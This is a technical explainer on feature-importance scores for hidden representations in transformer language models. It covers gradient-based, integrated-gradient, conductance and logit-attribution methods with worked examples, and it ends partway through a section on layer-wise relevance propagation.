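# Feature importance scores for embeddings: measuring how much intermediate representations influence a model's output

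## What a hidden representation is and what it means to score one

A language model is a neural network that takes a text, split into words or pieces of words called tokens, and computes how likely each possible continuation is. The model turns each token into a list of numbers, or vector, often called an embedding, and rewrites that vector layer by layer before it produces an output. A feature importance score for an embedding measures how much one of these vectors, or one part of it, contributes to the output. Researchers compute these scores to find out where in the network a prediction came from, for instance when a model has taken a word in the wrong sense.

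The older methods of this kind score the inputs to a network, such as the pixels of an image or the words of a review. *Captum* (Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues, 2021) describes a software library that also covers two other cases. Neuron attribution explains the value of one hidden unit by the inputs. Layer attribution, the case relevant here, explains the output by the units of a hidden layer. According to the paper, the layer methods are in most cases slight modifications of the input methods. The code changes only slightly, but the meaning of the scores changes more, because a hidden vector, unlike an input word, gradually takes in information from elsewhere in the text.

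### From four words to a prediction

Suppose a model processes the text "The steep bank was", where each word is one token. The model first looks up each token's vector, called its token embedding, in a table. This embedding is the same in every context, so "bank" starts with the same vector here as in "The closed bank was".

The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write one layer of a transformer, the standard design for these models, as two additions. Leaving out a rescaling step before each, they are

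$$x_i^{\text{mid}} = x_i^{l-1} + \sum_h \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}^{h}\, x_j^{l-1} W_{OV}^{h}, \qquad x_i^{l} = x_i^{\text{mid}} + \text{FFN}(x_i^{\text{mid}}).$$

Here $x_i^l$ is the vector at position $i$ after layer $l$. The first addition comes from attention. Each attention head $h$ multiplies the vectors at position $i$ and all earlier positions by a learned matrix $W_{OV}^h$, then adds them up with weights $a_{ij}^h$ that it computes from the vectors. The second addition comes from a feed-forward network (FFN), which works on each position separately. Therefore, only attention moves information between positions, and only forwards, since $j$ never exceeds $i$.

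Both steps add to what is already there, so the vector at a position is a running total. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) gives this as a formula in which the state after any layer equals the initial state plus all the updates so far. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) prefer to call the running total the "residual stream" rather than an "embedding", because part of the stream at one position is often used for information about other tokens. A hidden representation is the vector in the stream at one position after a given layer.

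After the last layer, the model multiplies the final vector by one more matrix, the unembedding, to get a raw score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then converts the logits to probabilities. To predict the word after "was", the model uses only the final vector at "was". As *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) points out, the last position is also the only one with access to the whole input. The model in that paper has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 dimensions, so our four words produce 132 vectors (counting the token embeddings), or about 540,000 numbers that someone could score.

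The vector at "bank" can affect the word that follows "was" only if attention in a later layer carries part of it to "was". No attention comes after the final layer, so the final-layer vector at "bank" has no influence on that word, whatever it contains.

### Why the vector at "bank" is no longer only about "bank"

In *ICA Lens*, Liu and Han (2026) followed four uses of "bank" in one paragraph through GPT-2 Small, a 12-layer model. They used independent component analysis, a statistical method that finds directions along which the vectors have an unusually lopsided or spiky distribution. People then labelled those directions from example texts. At the token embedding, all four uses had the same components, with labels such as "Bank, Mortgage" and "Letter B". By layer 10, their components differed. The vector for "Maya stopped at the bank" had strong components labelled "Department" and "Investment",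 while the vector for "sitting on the grassy bank" had "Crouch, Sit", "Body Movement" and "Area, Field", which describe the scene more than the noun.

In the fourth use, the text has just mentioned "counters, accounts, and vaults" and continues "then a bank of earth holding the river in place". A human reader knows this is a riverbank, but the components at "bank" still include "Investment" because "river" comes later and attention at "bank" cannot reach later words. It would be wrong to conclude from a score of this vector that the model had misunderstood the word, since the model had not yet processed the text that makes the meaning clear. This limit on what the vector can contain follows from the architecture, so it holds even though the labels are working descriptions and the example is a single paragraph.

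How far the mixing goes is less settled. Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, studied BERT, an older model in which attention runs in both directions. They found strong mixing, with the original token's contribution shrinking at every layer but usually remaining the largest. They could still recover the input token from its hidden vector to a large degree, though less reliably in later layers. *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (2021) reports a low ratio of context mixing in BERT-type models and interprets this as consistent with gradual mixing. *LLMs Explain't* (2026) reports a faster change, with the similarity between a token's hidden vector and its own embedding dropping substantially by the middle layers. That drop alone would be weak evidence of mixing, since the feed-forward steps also change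 the vector without bringing in anything from other positions. After ten layers, the vector at "bank" probably still carries the word, along with a good deal of what came before it.

### What can carry a score

The most obvious object to score is the whole vector at one position after one layer. Each layer adds its output to this vector, so the vector after layer eleven contains most of what it contained after layer ten. Scores for the same position at successive layers therefore overlap, and adding them up counts the same material many times.

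Scoring a layer's added output, meaning what one attention head or one feed-forward step contributes at one position, avoids the double counting. Ferrando and colleagues show that the logits at the last position are a sum of such contributions, each multiplied by the unembedding matrix, plus a term for the token embedding. An early layer's output can also affect the logits indirectly, by changing what later layers compute, but this sum counts that effect as part of the later layers' contributions.

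The smallest part to score is a single dimension, one of the 4,096 numbers. Elhage and colleagues point out that the residual stream has no privileged basis. One could rotate the space, adjust every matrix that touches it, and have a model that behaves identically. Dimension 1,732 would then hold a different quantity and could get a different score. (The units inside a feed-forward network are less affected, because a nonlinear function acts on each of them separately, which fixes the axes.) A direction in the space rotates with everything else, so it still represents the same quantity. Liu and Han's labelled components are directions, so a score on "Investment" is easier to defend than a score on dimension 1,732.

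### Three choices behind every number

The output is a list of logits, more than 50,000 of them in GPT-2, but an importance score measures influence on a single number, called the target score. For "The steep bank was", the target score might be the logit of "eroded". Researchers also use the probability, but softmax makes the probability of "eroded" depend on all the other logits, so a vector that only lowers the logit of "closed" counts as contributing to "eroded". A single logit avoids this problem, but adding 5 to every logit raises the target score by 5 without changing any probability. The difference between two logits, such as "eroded" minus "closed", cancels such shifts and is usually the better target for a question about word sense.

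Scoring a vector also requires a baseline, the reference value against which its contribution is measured. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) suggests choosing it by asking "what am I interested in measuring differences against?" Common answers are zero, an average, or the value from another input. Suppose the baseline for the vector at "bank" is its value in "The closed bank was". The noun and its position are the same in both inputs, so the difference between the vectors is roughly the difference that "steep" made. A baseline of zero removes the noun and its grammar along with the sense, so a high score could reflect any of them. Ordinary text would probably never produce a zero vector at that point either, so the later layers would have to process something unlike anything in training. Bau Lab's *Week 7* course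 notes warn that the choice of baseline can change scores dramatically and ask students to justify it every time.

Last, many methods give one number per dimension, so scoring a whole vector means combining thousands of numbers. Suppose one vector has contributions of +3, −3 and +0.5, and another has +1, +1 and 0. A signed sum gives 0.5 and 2, which ranks the second vector higher. The usual norm (square, add, take the root) gives about 4.3 and 1.4, which ranks the first higher. The signed sum shows whether the vector pushed the output toward or away from the target, but it lets large opposing effects cancel. The norm keeps those effects but loses their direction. Both are in common use, and it is hard to tell from a published heat map which one was used.

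### Four questions under one word

With all three choices made, "how important is this vector?" can still mean four things.

A vector's importance can mean sensitivity, which is how much the target score would change if the vector changed very slightly. Derivatives measure this. Importance can also mean the vector's share of the difference between the target score and its baseline value. A method satisfies completeness if the shares of all the vectors add up to the whole difference. Importance can also mean the effect on the output of replacing the vector with another value and running the rest of the model from there. Activation patching measures this effect using a value from another run.

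Sensitivity and replacement tests can easily give the same unit different scores. *How Important Is a Neuron?* (2018) describes a hidden unit with value 2 that feeds an output capped at 1. A small change to the unit doesn't affect the output, but setting the unit to zero reduces the output to zero.

The fourth question is what a person can read from the vector. *Contrastive Projection* (2026) compared "The steep bank was" with "The closed bank was" in Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, and translated the difference between the two vectors at "bank" into vocabulary words. One side of the difference gave "slopes, erosion, steep" and the other gave "doors, branch, closed", so a person can read the sense of "bank" from the vectors. This doesn't show whether the word after "was" depended on that sense. After the final layer, as we saw, the vector at "bank" can't affect that word, however legible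 it is.

Late-layer vectors can also be similar and still lead to different outputs. Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026), in *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, measured the distance between the vectors for two uses of a word in three models, the largest with 32 billion parameters. The distance peaked in the middle layers and then shrank, while the predictions kept diverging until the end. Replacing the late vectors still changed the output. In some of the test sentences, such as "The bank of the river was muddy", the clue to the word's meaning comes after the word. The vector at "bank" therefore cannot contain that clue, and part of the measured distance must come from other differences between the sentences. The finding about late vectors does not depend on the clue's position.

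### Two correct scores that disagree

Shrikumar and colleagues use a very small network to show what happens when two inputs each suffice for an output. In essence it computes

$$f(a,b) = \min(1,\, a+b), \qquad a = b = 1, \qquad \text{baseline } a = b = 0.$$

The output is 1, and at the baseline it is 0. Setting $a$ to zero leaves the output at $\min(1, 0+1) = 1$, so $a$ gets a removal score of 0. The derivative here is also zero. Inserting $a$ alone at the baseline raises the output from 0 to 1, so $a$ gets an insertion score of 1. The same holds for $b$. The removal scores therefore add up to 0 and the insertion scores to 2, while the total change to be explained is 1.

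Removal measures whether the output needs $a$ when $b$ is present, while insertion measures whether $a$ is enough without $b$. The two procedures disagree at $a = b = 1$ because the sum exceeds the function's cap. At $a = b = 0.4$, the sum stays under the cap, and both procedures give 0.4 for each part.

In "The steep bank was", the vectors at "steep" and "bank" may both hold the information that this is a slope by the middle layers, and attention at "was" can draw on either. Replacing only the vector at "bank" might therefore leave the prediction unchanged, even if that vector held useful information. Similarly, a high insertion score for the vector doesn't mean that the model needed it.

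Larger networks show the same behaviour. *Contextual Prediction Difference Analysis for Explaining Individual Image Classifications* (2019) reports that such saturation is widespread in image classifiers. For language models, Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, used two tests to compare methods that rank input tokens. The first test sets the embeddings of the top-ranked tokens to zero, and the second sets all the others to zero. On factual sentences in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which method did better depended on the test. Ranking by last-layer attention did slightly better than their own method in the first (5.26 against 5.79, lower is better) but much worse in the second (24.83 against 33.88, higher is better).

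In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of scores for input features, Sarpong and Commey (2026) cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They argue that asking which of two methods is correct is usually ill-posed, because each rests on its own assumptions. This seems only partly right for hidden representations. Once someone has chosen the vector, the target score, the baseline, and either removal or insertion, anyone with access to the model can measure the resulting number, so a method meant to estimate it can be wrong.

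## Scores from derivatives

One forward run and one backward pass, the procedure that computes gradients during training, give the derivative of the target score with respect to every hidden vector at once. This takes much less computation than replacing each of the 132 hidden vectors for "The steep bank was" in turn, which requires 132 runs of the model. The scores in this section all start from that derivative, but differ in what it is multiplied by and where it is computed.

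Let $h$ be the vector at "bank" after some layer, and let $h'$ be its baseline. Let $F(h)$ be the target score, for instance the logit of "eroded" minus the logit of "closed", computed by running the later layers from $h$ with the vectors at the other positions in that layer held fixed.

### Gradient norm and gradient × activation

The gradient has one entry per dimension, $\partial F/\partial h_k$, which is the rate at which the target score changes as dimension $k$ changes. The simplest score is the length of this list:

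$$\|\nabla F(h)\| = \sqrt{\sum_k \left(\frac{\partial F}{\partial h_k}\right)^2}.$$

This gradient norm is the highest rate at which a small change to $h$, in any direction, could move the target score. It has no sign, and it doesn't measure how large $h$ is in the directions that affect the score. If $h = (2, -1)$ and the gradient is $(0.5, 3)$, the norm is about 3.04, almost all of it from the second dimension.

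Gradient × activation brings in the vector itself, measured from the baseline:

$$\sum_k (h_k - h'_k)\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial h_k}.$$

With a baseline of zero, the same example gives $2 \times 0.5 + (-1) \times 3 = -2$. The vector lowers the target score by about 2 if $F$ is close to a straight line between the baseline and $h$. *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) uses the vector from another run as the baseline and describes the method as a Taylor approximation, which extends the slope at one point over the whole distance.

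That extension can overstate a unit's contribution. Suppose a hidden unit $y$ feeds the function $\max(y-1, 0)$, an example adapted from *How Important Is a Neuron?*. If $y$ is 1.1, the output is 0.1, but the slope is 1, so gradient × activation gives the unit a score of 1.1, eleven times the output.

Transformers such as GPT-2 and Llama rescale the final vector to a standard size just before the unembedding, a step the layer equations left out. Doubling that vector therefore leaves every logit practically unchanged, so the slope along the vector's own direction is about zero. With a zero baseline, gradient × activation measures exactly this slope, so the final vector at "was" gets a total score of about zero whatever word the model predicts, even though it is the only final vector the model uses for that prediction. A baseline from another run usually avoids this problem, because the difference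 $h - h'$ points in a different direction from $h$.

### Integrated gradients and the capped sum

Both scores use the derivative at a single point. In the capped sum from the previous section, $\min(1, a+b)$ with $a = b = 1$, both derivatives are 0. Gradient × activation therefore gives 0 to each part, although the two together raised the output from 0 to 1. This is called saturation. The output depends on $a$ and $b$ but has reached a level where small changes to them no longer affect it.

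Sundararajan, Taly and Yan proposed integrated gradients in 2017 as a remedy, originally for the inputs to a network. The method moves in small steps from the baseline to the actual value and averages the gradient along the way. For a hidden layer the formula is

$$\text{IG}_k = (h_k - h'_k)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(h' + \alpha(h-h')\big)}{\partial h_k}\,d\alpha,$$

where $\alpha$ runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the actual vector. In the example, the path passes through the points $(\alpha, \alpha)$ and the output is $\min(1, 2\alpha)$. Each derivative is 1 until $\alpha$ reaches 0.5, and 0 from then on. The average is 0.5 and the distance is 1, so $a$ and $b$ each get 0.5, and the two scores add up to the full change of 1.

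They have to add up. At every step, the terms for $a$ and $b$ together equal the rate at which the output is changing, and adding up a rate of change gives the total change. This is why integrated gradients satisfies completeness:

$$\sum_k \text{IG}_k = F(h) - F(h').$$

The argument works for any smooth path, so completeness alone doesn't determine how to divide the credit. A path that first raises $a$ to 1 and then raises $b$ gives $a$ a score of 1 and $b$ a score of 0, which also add up to 1. The straight path treats the two alike and gives each a score of 0.5, but this matches neither the removal score of $a$, which was 0, nor its insertion score, which was 1.

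If only the vector at "bank" moves away from its baseline, the integral is unnecessary for scoring that vector as a whole. The scores of its dimensions add up to $F(h) - F(h')$, the result of the replacement test, which one extra run of the model measures directly. Integration is useful for dividing one vector's effect among its dimensions, or for dividing the change among the vectors at all four positions when they move together.

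### Internal influence and conductance

Integrated gradients averages over points between a baseline and one input. Leino, Sen and colleagues (2018), in *Influence-Directed Explanations for Deep Convolutional Networks*, allow an average over any distribution $P$ of inputs. Their score, which later papers call internal influence, is

$$\chi_k = \int \left.\frac{\partial F}{\partial h_k}\right|_{h(x)} P(x)\,dx,$$

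where $h(x)$ is the hidden vector that the network computes from input $x$. If $P$ contains a single input, the score is the plain gradient. If $P$ is spread evenly along the line from a baseline input to the actual one, the score resembles integrated gradients without the final multiplication. *Influence Patterns for Explaining Information Flow in BERT* (2020) uses this second choice to study why BERT prefers "is" to "are" in a sentence.

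$P$ can also cover a whole class of inputs, an option the other scores in this section don't have. Leino and colleagues used this on VGG16, an image classifier, to find the units that matter for a class in general. They switched off all but the most influential units in a 4,096-unit layer. The reduced network recognised 71% of chainsaw images, compared with 14% for the full network. Choosing units by how active they were gave only 21%, so an active unit doesn't necessarily contribute much to the output.

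The missing multiplication matters when someone reads the score as the unit's share of the change in output. Suppose a unit computes $y = -x$, the output is $y$, and $x$ goes from 0 to 1. The output falls by 1, yet the unit's internal influence is +1. This score is correct as a measure of sensitivity, since raising $y$ would raise the output, but it has the wrong sign as a measure of the unit's contribution.

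Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan, who give this example in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, proposed conductance instead. It starts from integrated gradients on the inputs. The score of input $i$ contains the derivative $\partial F/\partial x_i$, and if every route from that input to the output passes through the hidden layer, the chain rule splits the derivative into one term per hidden unit:

$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i} = \sum_k \frac{\partial F}{\partial h_k}\,\frac{\partial h_k}{\partial x_i}.$$

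Keeping only the term for unit $k$ gives the part of input $i$'s score that flows through that unit. Adding up those parts over all inputs gives the unit's total conductance:

$$\text{Cond}_k = \sum_i (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial h_k}\,\frac{\partial h_k}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

Since the terms for all the units add up to the original input scores, the conductances of a layer add up to $F(x) - F(x')$. In a transformer, this requires the layer to include the residual stream at every position. The units of one feed-forward network aren't enough, because the stream carries information around them.

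Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, simplified the formula by moving the sum over inputs inside the integral. The inner sum is then just the speed at which the unit changes as the input moves:

$$\text{Cond}_k = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial h_k}\,\frac{dh_k}{d\alpha}\,d\alpha.$$

One computes conductance by running the network at a series of points between the baseline input and the actual input, multiplying the gradient at each point by the unit's change since the last point, and adding up the products. Conductance is therefore integrated gradients at the hidden layer, but along a different path from the one layer integrated gradients uses. Layer integrated gradients follows a straight line between two hidden vectors, while conductance follows the usually bent path that the hidden vector takes when the input moves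 in a straight line.

The bend can change the scores. Suppose $a$ and $b$ in the capped sum are hidden units that depend on a single input $x$, with $a = x$ and $b = x^2$. As $x$ goes from 0 to 1, their sum reaches the cap when $x$ is about 0.62, after $a$ has risen by 0.62 and $b$ by 0.38.

| Score | $a$ | $b$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × activation | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Layer integrated gradients | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
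| Internal influence, along the line of inputs | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.24 |
| Conductance | 0.62 | 0.38 | 1 |

Conductance gives $a$ the higher score because $a$ rose faster before the cap took effect. This probably does not make $a$ more important for the actual input, where both units are 1 and swapping them would change nothing.

Experiments don't clearly favour the more elaborate formulas either. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan removed filters, which are groups of units, one at a time from an image classifier and compared each score with the resulting drop in the output. The correlation was 0.92 for gradient × activation, 0.79 for conductance and 0.49 for internal influence. In a network that rates the sentiment of reviews, the correlations were 0.99, 0.88 and −0.43, in the same order. They discount gradient × activation's lead as an artefact, because removing one filter is much like taking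 a derivative. That seems too quick, since many people want a score to tell them what would happen if they removed one thing. Conductance did better at choosing filters that identify a class of images. A simple classifier reached 69% accuracy using five filters chosen by conductance, 57% using five chosen by gradient × activation and 49% using five chosen by internal influence.

Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje reset many units at once, which should give integration more of an advantage. In the second layer of a handwritten-digit classifier, they reset to baseline the 10% of units furthest from it, then compared the actual change in output with the sum of the scores. The average error was 255.5 for conductance with ten steps and 255.3 for the gradient times the difference from baseline. Conductance took 564 seconds and the simpler score about 14. They warn that the errors probably won't be this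 close in other networks, because the simpler score fails under saturation. None of the networks tested was a transformer.

### What the baseline and the path do to the result

Completeness holds for every baseline, so it doesn't help in choosing one. In the capped sum, a baseline of zero gives $a$ and $b$ scores of 0.5 each. If the baseline is instead the average over some set of inputs, say 0.2 for $a$ and 0.6 for $b$, the output at the baseline is 0.8 and the scores sum to the remaining 0.2. Integrated gradients gives about 0.13 to $a$ and 0.07 to $b$, because $a$ is further from its average. If both averages were 0.5, the output at the baseline would already be at the cap, and both scores would be 0.

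An average baseline removes credit for whatever the averaged inputs have in common, so the scores depend on which inputs are averaged. Averaging over many uses of "bank" leaves mainly the credit for what is particular to this use, while averaging over all words also leaves credit for the noun itself.

A zero baseline gives badly wrong scores at the final vector. As the vector grows from zero, the rescaling step brings it to full size almost immediately, so nearly all of the change in the logits happens before $\alpha$ reaches 0.01. A calculation with 50 evenly spaced steps misses this change, and the scores add up to almost zero. Comparing their sum with $F(h) - F(h')$ would reveal the error, which is a good reason to report both numbers.

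Another option is to run the model on a text made only of padding, the filler tokens that bring short texts up to a common length, and use the resulting vectors as the baseline. Unlike zeros, these vectors come from the model's own layers. But developers usually train models to ignore padding, so the vectors are probably an accident of training, and it is hard to see why they should count as neutral.

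The points between the baseline and the actual vector raise a similar doubt. For example, the midpoint between the vectors at "bank" in "The steep bank was" and "The closed bank was" is the average of the two. Texts consist of whole words from a finite vocabulary, so the vectors they produce are separate points, and a straight line between two of them runs through the gaps. The later layers never processed the vectors in these gaps during training, yet the gradients there count as much in the average as the gradient at the actual vector. They can't change the total, which depends only on the two ends of the line, but they can change how it is divided among dimensions and positions.

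Conductance only moves this problem to the inputs. The early layers produce every hidden vector on its path, but they compute these vectors from blends of token embeddings that no text contains. *Influence Patterns* defends the straight path by its provable properties, but these are properties of the scores and don't show that the vectors along the path are realistic. Sanyal and Ren suggested in 2021 choosing points close to real word embeddings. This helps with inputs because there is a fixed list of embeddings to choose from, but there is no such list for hidden vectors. Sarpong and Commey treat the baseline and the path as part of a method's definition, and it seems right to regard scores computed along different paths as answers to different questions.

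### When the output compares two texts

Some models turn a whole text into one embedding. A search engine, for example, can then compare the embeddings of a query and a document. The output is a similarity between two texts, so a score for a single word makes little sense. "Coffee" in one text raises the similarity only if the other text is related to coffee.

Möller, Nikolaev and Padó (2023), in *An Attribution Method for Siamese Encoders*, therefore score pairs. A Siamese encoder applies the same network $e$ to both texts, $a$ and $b$, and the similarity is the product $e(a)^\top e(b)$. Their method differentiates this with respect to both texts at once, which picks out effects that need something from each. The score for dimension $i$ of the first text and dimension $j$ of the second is

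$$A_{ij} = (a_i - r_{a,i})\,\big(J_a^\top J_b\big)_{ij}\,(b_j - r_{b,j}).$$

Here $r_a$ and $r_b$ are baselines made of padding. $J_a$ is the table of derivatives of the encoder's output with respect to the first text, averaged along the straight path from $r_a$ to $a$, and $J_b$ is the same for the second text. Summing the entries for each pair of tokens gives a table with one row per token of the first text and one column per token of the second. The method can also start from the vectors after an intermediate layer. The table then divides the similarity among pairs of hidden representations.

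For the table to add up to the similarity, the baseline must have zero similarity to every text. Möller and colleagues achieved this by subtracting the baseline's embedding from all the others. They also had to stop scaling embeddings to unit length, because a zero vector can't be scaled that way. Both steps change the model, which then needs further training. Their best adjusted model agreed with human similarity ratings slightly less well than the standard version, with a rank correlation of 85.9 against 87.6, where 100 is perfect agreement. For a RoBERTa model without earlier training on sentence similarity, the figure fell from 86.1 to 77.7. The scores explain the adjusted model, so the method can't be applied directly to an encoder already in use.

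The number of steps needed depends heavily on the layer. In the best model, 50 steps reduced the error at layer 9 to about 0.005. Layer 7 needed 1,000 steps to reach an error of 0.002, and at earlier layers the error had not begun to settle after 2,500 steps. An equally deep RoBERTa model had an error of 0.01 even at the inputs, so the depth of the layer can't be the only reason that earlier layers needed more steps.

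In an example scored at layer 9, the method linked "not" and "good" in one sentence to "bad" in the other. Across 1,000 sentence pairs, 38% of the scores at layer 11 were negative, which means that mismatches as well as matches affected the similarity. At the output representation, 95% were positive, so the scores showed few mismatches. Pairs of nouns and verbs made up most of the highest scores. The top 5% of token pairs added up to 77% of the similarity on average, but the standard deviation was 133 percentage points, so a short list of top pairs can be very misleading for a particular sentence. Reducing that deviation to below 5 points required including at least 78% of all pairs.

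Möller and colleagues call the scores "provably correct" because they add up exactly to the prediction. This claims too much, because the proof covers only the total. A different baseline or path would produce a different table of scores that also adds up to its own total.

### The theorem about complete and linear scores

*Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves that scores can add up correctly and still do no better than random guessing at inferring how a model's output would respond to changing a feature near its actual value. The theorem covers methods, such as integrated gradients, that are both complete and linear. Linear means that the scores for a sum of two models are the sums of the scores for each model. In the worst case, a person who uses the scores to detect such a response will raise false alarms at least as often as they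 detect it correctly.

A complete method's score doesn't show whether a slight increase in a feature would raise or lower the output. Consider two models that depend on a single feature $z$, with baseline 0 and actual value 1. Model A computes $F(z) = z$. Model B's output rises from 0 at $z = 0$ to 1.2 at $z = 0.8$, then falls, passing through 1 at $z = 1$. Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, show that when a model depends on only one feature, any complete method that gives zero to features that never matter must give that feature a score of exactly $F(1) - F(0)$. Both models therefore get a score of 1, even though raising $z$ slightly above 1 raises the output of A and lowers the output of B. The plain gradient at $z = 1$ distinguishes them, since it is +1 for A and −1 for B. It isn't complete, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

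The theorem requires the class of possible models to be moderately rich, so that it includes functions that bend as B does. According to the paper, neural networks easily satisfy this condition. The question must also be local, with the baseline outside the region in question. If the baseline were 0.99, the score would give a good deal of information about the slope near 1. The result should carry over to hidden vectors, because the layers after the vector are themselves a neural network with that vector as input.

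What the theorem establishes is that bad cases exist in the class. It doesn't show how often a trained language model is one of them. Taimeskhanov and Garreau take its lesson to be that, when the underlying assumptions are too general, a large positive score isn't enough to conclude that a feature matters for the prediction. They also prove a limit on how far complete and linear scores can differ from gradient × activation. For features between 0 and 1, any score that is complete, linear, gives zero to irrelevant features and varies smoothly with the model must equal gradient × activation (measured from the baseline) plus a remainder of at most

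$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,L\,d\,M,$$

where $d$ is the number of features, $M$ is the model's greatest curvature, and $L$ measures how strongly the scores react to changes in the model. If the model is almost linear, all such methods nearly agree. With 4,096 dimensions, however, the bound is probably too loose to be useful unless the curvature is tiny. It is no help with the capped sum, where the function has a sharp corner and the curvature there has no limit.

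Arora and colleagues give the most direct reply. Their method learns an order of importance among hidden components by training on the effects of replacing them. They give two arguments that the theorem doesn't apply to it. First, completeness doesn't constrain an order, because adding 5 to every score leaves the order unchanged. Second, and more substantially in their view, theirs is "a method that directly optimizes the task", which Bilodeau and colleagues had themselves called for.

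The first reason shows only that the theorem doesn't cover the method, which could still be uninformative. The second reason is better, but it applies only to the task chosen for training. An order trained to preserve a model's answers when other components are replaced might not predict the effect of a small change to one vector. Arora and colleagues prove that after a single training step their scores equal, on average, a centred form of integrated gradients, so any protection the method has must come from later training.

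### Six scores on a clinical model

Mamalakis, Azevedo and colleagues (2026), in *A Monosemantic Attribution Framework for Stable Interpretability in Clinical Neuroscience*, applied several of these scores to one layer of a language model. They trained ModernBERT, a recent relative of BERT, to distinguish people with Alzheimer's disease from healthy controls using clinical data, and it reached 72% accuracy. At its 22nd and last layer, they computed gradient × activation, layer integrated gradients, conductance, the activations themselves, an ablation score and Gradient SHAP, which averages gradients over several baselines. They then repeated this after passing the layer's activations through a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a vector as a combination of a few directions out of a large set. They hypothesized that these directions would be easier to interpret and would make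 the scores more stable.

One study measured how much the scores changed relative to small changes in the input, where lower values are better. For gradient × activation in the Alzheimer's group, this was 5.61 on the original vectors and 5.63 after the autoencoder, so the autoencoder alone made almost no difference. Training another network to merge all six methods into one explanation reduced the value to 5.05 on the original vectors and 1.62 with the autoencoder.

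The value of 1.62 is not evidence that the merged scores are more accurate, because the merging network's training objective included the stability measures, and a method that gave every input the same scores would be perfectly stable. Derivative methods also agree more easily at the last layer, because only a short stretch of network remains after it and there is little curvature for a path to cross. Mamalakis and colleagues also tested the explanations on a second group of patients, from Latin America, where ModernBERT without further training was right only 55% of the time, so stable scores there describe a model that is little better than chance at telling the two groups apart.

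## Scores that divide the output into shares

Integrated gradients needs a baseline and a path to produce shares that add up. A transformer also allows a more direct approach, because much of its computation consists of sums, and a sum is already divided into its terms. The methods in this section follow those sums and need an extra rule for every step that isn't a sum.

### Direct logit attribution

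Since the final vector at "was" is a running total, each logit is a sum with one term per component. With the rescaling step included, the logit of a token $t$ is

$$\text{logit}_t = \sum_c \frac{x_c}{s} \cdot u_t.$$

Here $x_c$ is the output of one component (the token embedding counts as one), $s$ is the size of the whole final vector, and $u_t$ is the token's unembedding vector, which is its column of the unembedding matrix, including the learned weights of the rescaling step. Each term is one component's share of the logit, and researchers call this division direct logit attribution. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) applies it to single heads and single neurons. A head's output is a weighted sum over positions, so one can also divide its share into what came from "steep", from "bank" and so on. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) scores heads position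 by position in this way. The division also works for the difference between two logits, because that difference is linear in the rescaled vector too, as *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) explains.

The size $s$ causes a problem because it depends on all the components together. Suppose there are only two components, $p = (4, 0)$ and $q = (0, 3)$, and let $u = (1, 0)$. Here $s$ is the length of their sum, which is 5, so the target score is $4/5 = 0.8$. With $s$ held at 5, $p$ has a share of 0.8 and $q$ has a share of 0. If $s$ is recomputed after each removal, removing $q$ leaves $(4, 0)$, which has length 4, and the score rises to 1. Removing $p$ lowers the score to 0. The drops in score from removing $p$ and $q$ are therefore 0.8 and −0.2, which add up to 0.6 instead of 0.8.

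Holding $s$ at its value from the actual run makes the shares add up. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) does this and shows that each component's share corresponds to its direct effect in the causal inference sense, meaning the effect that doesn't pass through any later component.

But a fixed $s$ also gives credit to components that only make the final vector longer. In the example, a component $(0.8, 0.6)$ points in the same direction as the total, $(4, 3)$, so removing it would leave the score at 0.8, yet its share is 0.16. *READ* (2026) reports that this is a substantial problem in a video classifier, where 32–44% of the readout direction could not affect the logit. To correct this, it averages the gradient over each layer's own addition to the stream, because these additions are too large for a single derivative. The median layer moved the stream by 23.8% of its length and the first layer by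 97%.

A larger gap is that direct logit attribution doesn't credit a component for effects that pass through later layers. Suppose layer 5 adds the slope sense to the vector at "bank", and a head in layer 20 copies it to "was". Direct logit attribution gives the head all the credit. Dividing the head's share among positions shows that the information came from "bank", but not which layer put it there. The output of layer 5 at "bank" isn't a term in the sum, because the sum covers only the last position. To score that output, one has to trace the head's share back to earlier layers.

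### Relevance through one linear layer

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Bach and colleagues introduced for image classifiers in 2015, does this for the whole network. It starts with the logit as the total relevance and passes it back one layer at a time. If unit $j$ adds up its inputs $z_i$ with weights $w_{ij}$, each input receives relevance in proportion to what it contributed:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_i w_{ij}}{\sum_k z_k w_{kj} + \varepsilon}\, R_j.$$

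The small number $\varepsilon$ has the same sign as the sum and prevents division by zero.

Suppose two inputs contribute 6 and −2 to a sum of 4, and the unit has a relevance of 4 to distribute. Ignoring $\varepsilon$, the inputs receive $\tfrac{6}{4} \times 4 = 6$ and $\tfrac{-2}{4} \times 4 = -2$. If the unit had a relevance of only 2, they would receive 3 and −1. In both cases the shares add up to the unit's relevance, a property called conservation. If an input feeds several units, its relevance is the sum of the shares it receives from them. The same rule applies to the residual stream, where a layer's output is added to the existing vector.

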